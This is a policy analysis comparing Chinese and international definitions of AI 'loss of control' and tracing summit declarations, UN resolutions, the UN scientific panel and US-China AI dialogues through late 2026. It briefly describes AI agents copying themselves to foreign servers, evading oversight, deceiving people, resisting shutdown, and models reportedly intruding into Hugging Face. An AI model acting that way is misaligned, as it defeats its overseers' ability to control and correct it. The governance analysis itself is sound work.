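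TC260 added a response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide has four levels of severity and covers everything from preparation to recovery, but its ten incident types come from GB/T 20986-2023, an existing national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. A company that followed the guide would be less well prepared for an attack carried out by its own model than for an outside attack on it, for which it would be fairly well prepared. The recommended monitoring covers a service's inputs and outputs, and an AI agent could escape during internal testing, before any service exists.

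The binding rules are weaker on this point. The 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments before some public services open, but concern about political content shaped those assessments. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and cybersecurity, and that regulators could extend them to catastrophic risks, though this may take time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator became cautious about new binding law after the generative AI rules and used annual updates of the framework to keep its influence.

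Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, pledged in December 2024 to test their models, including for alignment, before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders can learn little from them. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites, so the government would struggle to check every developer itself.

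China may also restrict exports of AI models, though perhaps not for safety reasons. In the DigiChina discussion of July 2026, Arcesati mentioned media reports that limits on access to Chinese open-source models could be coming. Schaefer mentioned speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop releasing their models openly in any case, because training them is expensive and more powerful open models carry greater risks.

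Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing valuable know-how. Controls would fit the second motive better, because a model prone to escape would be dangerous inside China too, and an export licence would not reduce that danger. But a licensing rule would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model from leaving the country, which no Chinese safety rule clearly empowers them to do now.

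### Five cases under the Chinese and international definitions

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. "Yes" in the table means that the case counts as loss of control.

| Case | International definition | CISS glossary | TC260's frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to servers abroad | Yes, if removing the copies is extremely costly or impossible | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot produces banned political speech | No | Arguably yes | No, a risk of illegal output |
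| A foreign supplier can switch a model off | No | No | No, a supply-chain risk |
| Human judgment slowly decays | Only if people can hardly recover control | Yes, once people cannot oversee AI effectively | A social risk |
| A developer releases a dangerous open-weight model | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if weapons knowledge spreads |

Agreement is firmest on the copying agent. It has acted against its operator's wishes, and the operator may be unable to find or delete every copy. TC260 named both self-replication and the acquisition of outside resources in version 2.0. The scenario also mentions self-awareness, but a joint text should leave that word out because a lawyer could object that nobody could prove it. The definitions would still differ over an agent whose copies were easy to delete. It would already have been out of control under the CISS definition, but would only have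 come close under the international one.

Whether a chatbot that produces banned political speech counts as out of control depends on whose intentions count. Chinese law requires the provider to block certain political speech, so the chatbot has failed to do what its provider intended, which meets the first half of the CISS definition. TC260 treats illegal output separately from models that deceive or disobey, but in version 2.0 it also recommended guardrails to ensure the "controllability" of generated content. A rights-first government should therefore be much more careful about a duty to keep AI "controllable" than about a duty to prevent escape or resistance to shutdown, because the word "controllable" could bring censorship into the agreement.

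A model that a foreign supplier can switch off is under someone's control, so it is not a case of loss of control under any of the three. But the supplier's control is the problem for the country that depends on the model. TC260 blames "certain countries" for using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It also complains that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, where outsiders can hardly check them. A remote off switch is a sensible precaution against an AI system that misbehaves, but a Chinese official could still call the system uncontrollable because an American company holds the switch. An agreement that required such switches would have to specify who may use them, and would probably have to let the country where the model runs keep one of its own.

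Chinese thinking about loss of control may be broader than the international report's, which emphasizes active loss of control, because it gives more attention to the slow decay of human judgment. Under the CISS definition, officials who approve an AI system's decisions without understanding them have lost control once they can no longer intervene effectively, even if the system never disobeys. In version 2.0, TC260 worried that dependence on AI would weaken people's capacity for independent learning and research, though it listed this as a social risk. The party journal essay apparently went further and made human judgment part of human control. Beijing might therefore want a joint text to mention the decay of judgment. But it is unlikely to want foreigners assessing how Chinese schools or courts use AI, so the text would probably only express concern.

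Dangerous open-weight releases cause the most confusion, because version 2.0 applies the term 失控 to them directly. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists could get such knowledge and capabilities from AI. The international report would call this misuse. The developer has lost control in the everyday sense that it can't recall the model or repair its safeguards everywhere, a weakness of open models that TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0. If a joint text left "loss of control" undefined, a European delegation could think it covered only runaway machines, while the Chinese delegation thought it also covered the spread of weapons knowledge. The two dangers need different rules, because isolating a model during tests can stop it from escaping, but after a release the model's safety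 depends on everyone who downloads it.

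## What governments have signed together at summits and the United Nations

China, the United States and the EU have all endorsed one summit text that treats control over AI as a safety problem, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. China did not sign the statement that describes loss of control most exactly, and the summit text with the most endorsements omits the subject. None of these documents is legally binding, so they are stronger evidence of what governments were willing to say together than of what they would do.

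### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the AI Safety Summit (2023) in Britain, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could bring substantial risks through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm even if nobody intended it. The countries included China, the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia.

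The most natural reading of "issue of control" is runaway AI, because the phrase comes in a paragraph about frontier models, cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the wording is loose enough to cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can shut down. The drafters also did not specify whose intent they meant, so the words, like the CISS definition, could cover a model that produces banned speech.

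Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were much more specific. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight. Their examples were a model getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. These behaviours are specific enough for evaluators to test, unlike an "issue of control".

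China did not sign, and neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had both attended the Bletchley summit, so a missing signature does not prove that a government disliked the wording. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU had met in Seoul the day before and issued a shorter text. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) supports AI safety institutes but does not address loss of control. The leaders wanted cooperation on AI to protect and promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", which would have made it hard for China to join.

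In Paris, in February 2025, China and the EU endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every EU government voted in favour. The endorsing governments praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but they did not mention loss of control or the thresholds planned in Seoul. Britain, a rights-first state, said it declined because it found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

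The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most endorsers. An Indian embassy's copy of the text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers. The embassy's list includes China, the United States, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The declaration's closest reference to loss of control is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. It includes a promise to respect national sovereignty but does not mention human rights.

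According to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit on its last day, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration that same week because the declaration demanded little and does not govern anything.

### Two resolutions in one year

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July. It adopted both without a vote, which means no government objected strongly enough to insist on one. All EU member states can vote in the Assembly, though the EU itself cannot.

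The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is mainly about development, but it includes a strong paragraph on rights. In it, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Every member, including China, accepted this paragraph.

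The General Assembly resolution does not mention loss of control, although the American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when introducing it, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. A few of its provisions would still help reduce that risk. The Assembly encouraged states to support testing before AI systems come into use, and to let users and outsiders report incidents afterwards. It also favoured human oversight, but its example was a person reviewing an automated decision, which protects someone whom a computer has refused a loan but does little against a model that hides what it is doing.

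In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, about helping poorer countries to develop and use AI. It had more than 140 sponsors. The United States supported it, although it was openly quarrelling with China over technology. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised a new American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

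The table compares the texts. "Absent" means that the word or subject does not appear.

| Text | China, US and EU | Loss of control | Sovereignty | Human rights | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | All three | "Unintended issues of control" | Absent, but policies may vary with "national circumstances" | A need to protect them | Nothing binding; governments resolve to cooperate on research and risk |
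| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | US and EU | Evading oversight, deception, self-replication | Absent, but governments act in their own jurisdictions | Human rights law, according to each state's obligations | Nothing binding; ministers plan to identify risk thresholds |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | US and EU | Absent | Absent | Goes together with democratic values | Nothing binding; leaders support safety institutes |
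| Paris statement, 2025 | China and EU | Absent | Absent, but countries own their strategies | A basis for AI | Nothing binding; general promises on transparency and reliable information |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | All three | Absent | "Respecting national sovereignty" | Absent | Nothing; every initiative is voluntary |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Absent | Absent, but states keep distinct national approaches | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Recommendations only |
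| China-led resolution, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Absent | Absent, but aid follows "national needs, policies and priorities" | States must respect them, along with the UN Charter | Recommendations, plus a report from the Secretary-General |

China's own resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty", and the only text in the table that does is one the United States endorsed.

### How drafters reach agreement

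One way governments reach agreement is to put both sides' principles in the same sentence. In the third paragraph of the Chinese resolution, the UN General Assembly called for respect for the UN Charter, other international law and human rights. The Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states, so a Chinese diplomat can quote the reference to the Charter and a European diplomat the reference to human rights. The sentence leaves open which principle prevails when they conflict, as did the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

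Drafters also choose words that the two sides can read differently. The preamble to the Chinese resolution contains a warning that actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter could hinder AI development. Beijing could apply this to American export controls and investment limits, which Fu attacked at the time of the vote, while Washington could accept the wording because it considers those measures lawful.

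The meaning of "human oversight" varies even more. In the American resolution it covers the review of decisions that affect people, while the Seoul ministers used it for the ability to keep a model from acting on its own. A government can promise one kind of oversight without providing the other, so a future text on loss of control should describe the second kind directly.

Qualifying phrases further limit what governments committed to. The Bletchley Declaration uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, including in the sentence on whether governments would act on frontier risks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short New Delhi declaration, where the endorsers mostly "take note" of projects instead of adopting them, so a government could ignore all these projects without breaking its word.

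The last method is to leave a subject out. Both General Assembly resolutions exclude military AI. The New Delhi declaration leaves out human rights, and European governments knew this in advance. A draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to them on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. It already included respect for national sovereignty but not human rights, and the wording hardly changed afterwards.

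The EU and all 27 of its members endorsed the New Delhi declaration anyway. This suggests that rights-first states could accept a technical agreement on loss of control without a human rights clause. The evidence is limited, though, because the declaration gives no state any power over its people. European governments would have more reason to insist on rights in an agreement that required companies to keep records of what AI agents do.

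### Whether wider membership weakened the safety language

At first sight, texts with more endorsers seem less likely to address loss of control over AI. The Bletchley and Seoul texts, with fewer than 30 endorsers each, address it. The Paris statement had roughly twice as many endorsers and the New Delhi declaration three times as many, and neither addresses it. Both resolutions on AI from the 193-member General Assembly also omit it.

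The details fit this explanation less well. The leaders' declaration in Seoul had only 11 parties, the smallest group of all, and it did not mention loss of control either. Large groups can evidently agree on strong language on some subjects, since the General Assembly, the largest group, adopted a paragraph on stopping unlawful AI systems that is among the strongest passages on human rights in any of these texts.

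The hosts' priorities probably mattered more. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and the texts follow these themes. India wanted to spread the benefits of AI, and most of the countries it invited have no frontier developers. The American government also changed three weeks before the Paris summit. The Biden administration had helped write the Seoul statements, while the Trump administration saw international AI rules as a threat to American companies.

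China's presence does not explain the vaguer language well. Chinese officials accepted a sentence on control at Bletchley, and TC260's latest framework describes much the same behaviour as the Seoul ministers' paragraph. Beijing might object to other parts of the Seoul statement, such as the leading role of AI safety institutes, most of which belong to American allies. But no summit since Bletchley seems to have produced a text that tests whether China would sign the paragraph by itself.

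### The UN scientific panel

The UN's resolutions omit loss of control over AI, but the UN has begun to collect evidence on it through a scientific panel. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the international safety report, leads it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI.

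According to the news agency Rudaw, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and said some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) adds that the panel could not rule out catastrophic harm, because AI is advancing faster than science and government policy. "No guarantee" is a modest claim, since scientists can guarantee very little about future technology. The shutdown finding is more informative because it concerns something systems have already done.

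According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel also reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel also pointed out that governments need evidence to act on, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

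The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the report less useful but easier for sovereignty-first governments to accept, since a panel that prescribes nothing can hardly interfere in their internal affairs. The panel is not a substitute for agreement between governments, because none of them has to adopt its findings. Its report on loss of control and the one that Bengio chairs separately are also less independent of each other than their different sponsors suggest.

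### The Geneva dialogue

Under a mandate from the General Assembly, governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The meeting was meant for discussion, not treaty negotiation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that more than 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers.

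The Group of 77 and China, represented by Uruguay, had the clearest list of priorities. It described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77 and China, 2026). The bloc wanted full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", and did not mention human rights. It called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential, but argued that countries need practical support to put them into effect.

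China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), he defines digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". Free choice and coercion are also the two parts of the legal test in the Nicaragua judgment. The definition also suits China commercially, since it protects countries that want to buy Chinese models despite American pressure. The summary does not mention loss of control, which Xi Jinping raised in Shanghai 11 days later.

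Roberto Viola of the European Commission described the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law". In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. Viola also said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing and preparation across borders. This is the part of the European statement that bears most directly on loss of control, and it does not depend on a particular view of human rights. Viola made the statement ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's models. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 countries, wanted the whole process to be based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global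 Dialogue on AI*.

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister to the first UN Global AI Dialogue. Richardson, who attended, recalls in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026) that Strickland argued governments should use AI widely and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand the technology better. The American position had softened slightly by then. At the Security Council in September 2025, the United States had opposed UN governance of AI (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). But in June 2026 a State Department official said the country saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Those harms would seem to include an AI system escaping from a test and breaking into a foreign company.

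By that summer all four parties were invoking sovereignty, but for different purposes. The Group of 77 meant freedom to set its own policies, and Jia meant freedom to choose suppliers. Viola spoke of a "sovereign AI ecosystem", meaning European computing capacity. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts "real AI sovereignty" with global governance and offers American technology as the way to achieve that sovereignty. The parties could therefore easily agree to a clause on respect for sovereignty, but it would settle very little. Stating who carries out each duty and under whose law would be more useful.

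According to Richardson's notes, several leaders, including the president of Ireland, warned that the top companies were moving towards self-improving AI with less human control. They thought only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The other groups included companies, academics and civil society, and most of them ranked safety first.

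The result probably reflects the UN's majority of developing countries, which have little of the technology, according to the panel's figures on computing power. The ITU does not break down the governments' answers by country, so it is unclear whether European governments agreed with African ones. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who write to the UN about AI may worry about it more than others do. A government that ranks capacity-building first does not necessarily oppose safety rules, but it may refuse to spend much effort on them until it gets something else.

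The dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, the first two being the promise of AI for development and the unequal capacity to build and govern it. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has no mandate beyond that session. Specialists at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues helped to organise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

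### Military AI

Governments discuss military AI in separate talks, where China and the United States have moved further from joint texts. Both endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States accepted the text but China declined it. Neither signed the declaration in Spain in early 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

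China refused because it objected to particular texts. It accepts both the principle of human control and the military use of AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit in Spain, China's representative said that countries should make sure weapon systems "always remain under human control" and give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

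"Human control" of weapons usually means that a person decides when to use force. A drone that selects and attacks a target without human approval may be doing what its commander wanted, in which case it is not an example of loss of control. A military system that acts against its own commanders raises both problems, but governments have a strong reason to keep such a failure secret, because reporting it would reveal a weakness to a rival. An agreement that begins with civilian developers would avoid this difficulty, but it would leave out some of the systems whose escape would be most dangerous.

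### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In the newest proposal, made on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, returned to the subject of Bletchley and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

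The G20 is a promising place to negotiate the compact. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil and the EU, so it brings together sovereignty-first and rights-first states, including the home countries of nearly all frontier developers. It is also small enough for detailed drafting. But it works by consensus, so any member could reduce the compact to a list of voluntary projects like the one from New Delhi.

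It is too early to know how Beijing will respond. The central principle should cause little trouble, because Xi used almost the same words in July when he asked countries to always keep AI under human control. Disclosure of incidents is also close to what TC260 and several Chinese scholars recommend. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. China would probably see checks by foreign inspectors as interference, and the Trump administration would see them as the global governance it rejects. Both might accept checks by their own national bodies, with a common method and an agreed form for reporting results.

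Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. Chinese commentators already complain that the United States asks others to accept safety rules it lacks at home, and they could now say the same of Britain.

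## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

Britain's Manchester Compact would need the support of the United States and China, which have discussed AI directly since 2024. The two governments have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI and be able to warn each other about AI incidents. They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident, and neither has accepted any limit on how its companies develop AI.

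### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks were instead meant to cover military uses of AI, but they agree that the delegations were mismatched and that the talks drifted into politics and trade.

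MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts. That would help, but the two governments also wanted to discuss different things, and sending Chinese engineers would not have solved that problem if their instructions were to ask about chips. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese diplomat could reply that export controls affected China's AI industry more than anything on the American agenda.

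In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unofficial talks between experts had helped to prepare this statement. It does not cover AI systems escaping from their developers. Even with a leader personally making the decision, an AI system could still wrongly report an incoming attack to that leader.

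MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was a declaration, not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This suits the rule of non-interference well, since neither side gained a right to inspect or judge the other. Either could also change its policy without breaking a legal obligation.

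The statement is also good evidence that states can cooperate despite disagreeing over rights. Biden's government had sanctioned Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs, and it did not withdraw its criticism or ask China to accept that criticism as part of the nuclear statement.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Talks on AI resumed after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had a practical reason to want talks with Washington.

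After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Bessent was describing protection against misuse by criminals and terrorists, while Guo's phrase could cover any subject.

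Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would be hard to achieve with China's leading models, because most of them are open-weight. A protocol would have to either exempt open-weight releases or restrict them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure over these releases as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They would limit the dialogue to exchanging methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining. Other American specialists wanted more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones in the United States, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggested red lines and a mechanism for managing crises.

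### The September agreement

The two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks gave them a regular channel for discussing AI, but also put AI safety alongside tariffs and export controls, which had helped derail the Geneva meeting.

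*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The leaders agreed to a version of this when Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House and the State Council, China's cabinet, then published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

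| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

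The most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless for now, but it could matter in a binding agreement because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, the AI models' attack on Hugging Face would not have been an "SI incident".

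Neither version mentions loss of control, though "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include it and almost any other AI issue. The incident channel is more useful, since one government could use it to tell the other that a model had escaped from a test, or that criminals had used a chatbot to attack a bank. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries guard against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he also urged safeguards to keep the technology under human control.

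Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had recommended five results for the September talks. The governments achieved the first, an emergency line, at least on paper. They also achieved part of another, a date for further talks. They did not adopt the other three: a definition of a "genuine security threat", a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public, and a presidential statement on loss of control. The definition is the most serious omission, because Beijing had asked for something similar. In August, China's state broadcaster posted that the talks should begin by separating real security threats from ordinary technological competition.

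Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the summit's results in full, from tariffs and Iran to two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. None of them concerns human rights or requires either government to submit its AI laws to foreign judgment. The first item comes closest to a statement of principle, basing the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity. "Respect" is a standard term in Chinese diplomacy and usually includes respect for another country's political system, so adding it probably pleased Beijing.

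The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) notes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued working groups that could keep problems from escalating. The governments will have to decide which channel to use if a military AI system malfunctions, because a warning sent to trade officials might reach the generals too late.

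### The exchange planned for November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026).

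Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported in *What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?* that the two sides planned to make progress on specific problems in November, citing a person involved in the negotiations. The article suggested that the governments could first agree on categories of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and finally give more countries a voice.

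The second suggestion from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, goes further than anything in the September texts. It wanted the reporting rules to cover model escapes and to include consequences for a government that fails to report. The account does not speak formally for the government, and China might not accept such consequences in practice, but its public proposal of enforceable duties on this danger is still significant. A reporting duty would not let the United States judge Chinese law, but somebody would have to decide whether China had broken its promise.

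Abiri wants the dialogue to cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would address the danger earlier than incident reports do, but it would be harder to negotiate because it would bring the talks much closer to each country's domestic rules.

### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.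 A missile defence system that fires automatically would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two.

Beijing's account confirms none of them. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal and does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no agreed safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either.

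Bessent may be right despite China's silence. Chinese officials had already said publicly that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi could have agreed without changing policy. But the White House had also reported an agreement on the term "super intelligence" that the Chinese text did not reflect, so it is safer to treat the military understanding as an American report until China confirms it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

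Trump gave a vaguer account of the civilian side. He told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, it is unclear whether the guardrails would apply to escaped models, terrorists or anything specific. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The leaders still discussed AI safety, but the new limits may have made it harder to agree on details.

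### Extending the nuclear statement to other powers

Sun Chenghao, a specialist in US-China relations at Tsinghua University, has proposed extending the 2024 nuclear statement to other powers. Britain and France should find it easy to join, because they made a similar pledge with the United States in 2022. Russia would be a more valuable addition, since it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

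Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

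The promised dialogue would be a natural place to take up Sun's idea. A declaration like the one from 2024 asks governments to state their own policy and doesn't require them to admit inspectors, so it would barely limit Russia's sovereignty. India and Pakistan have a particular reason to join, because each country's missiles could reach the other within minutes, and such short warning times make it tempting to automate a response. More signatures would strengthen the expectation that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, though they would not make the promise easier to check. They would also do nothing about a civilian model that escapes from a company's servers.

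### American resistance to shared rules

The Trump administration objects to international AI rules, whatever values they contain. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Stan reports that after the September agreement Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

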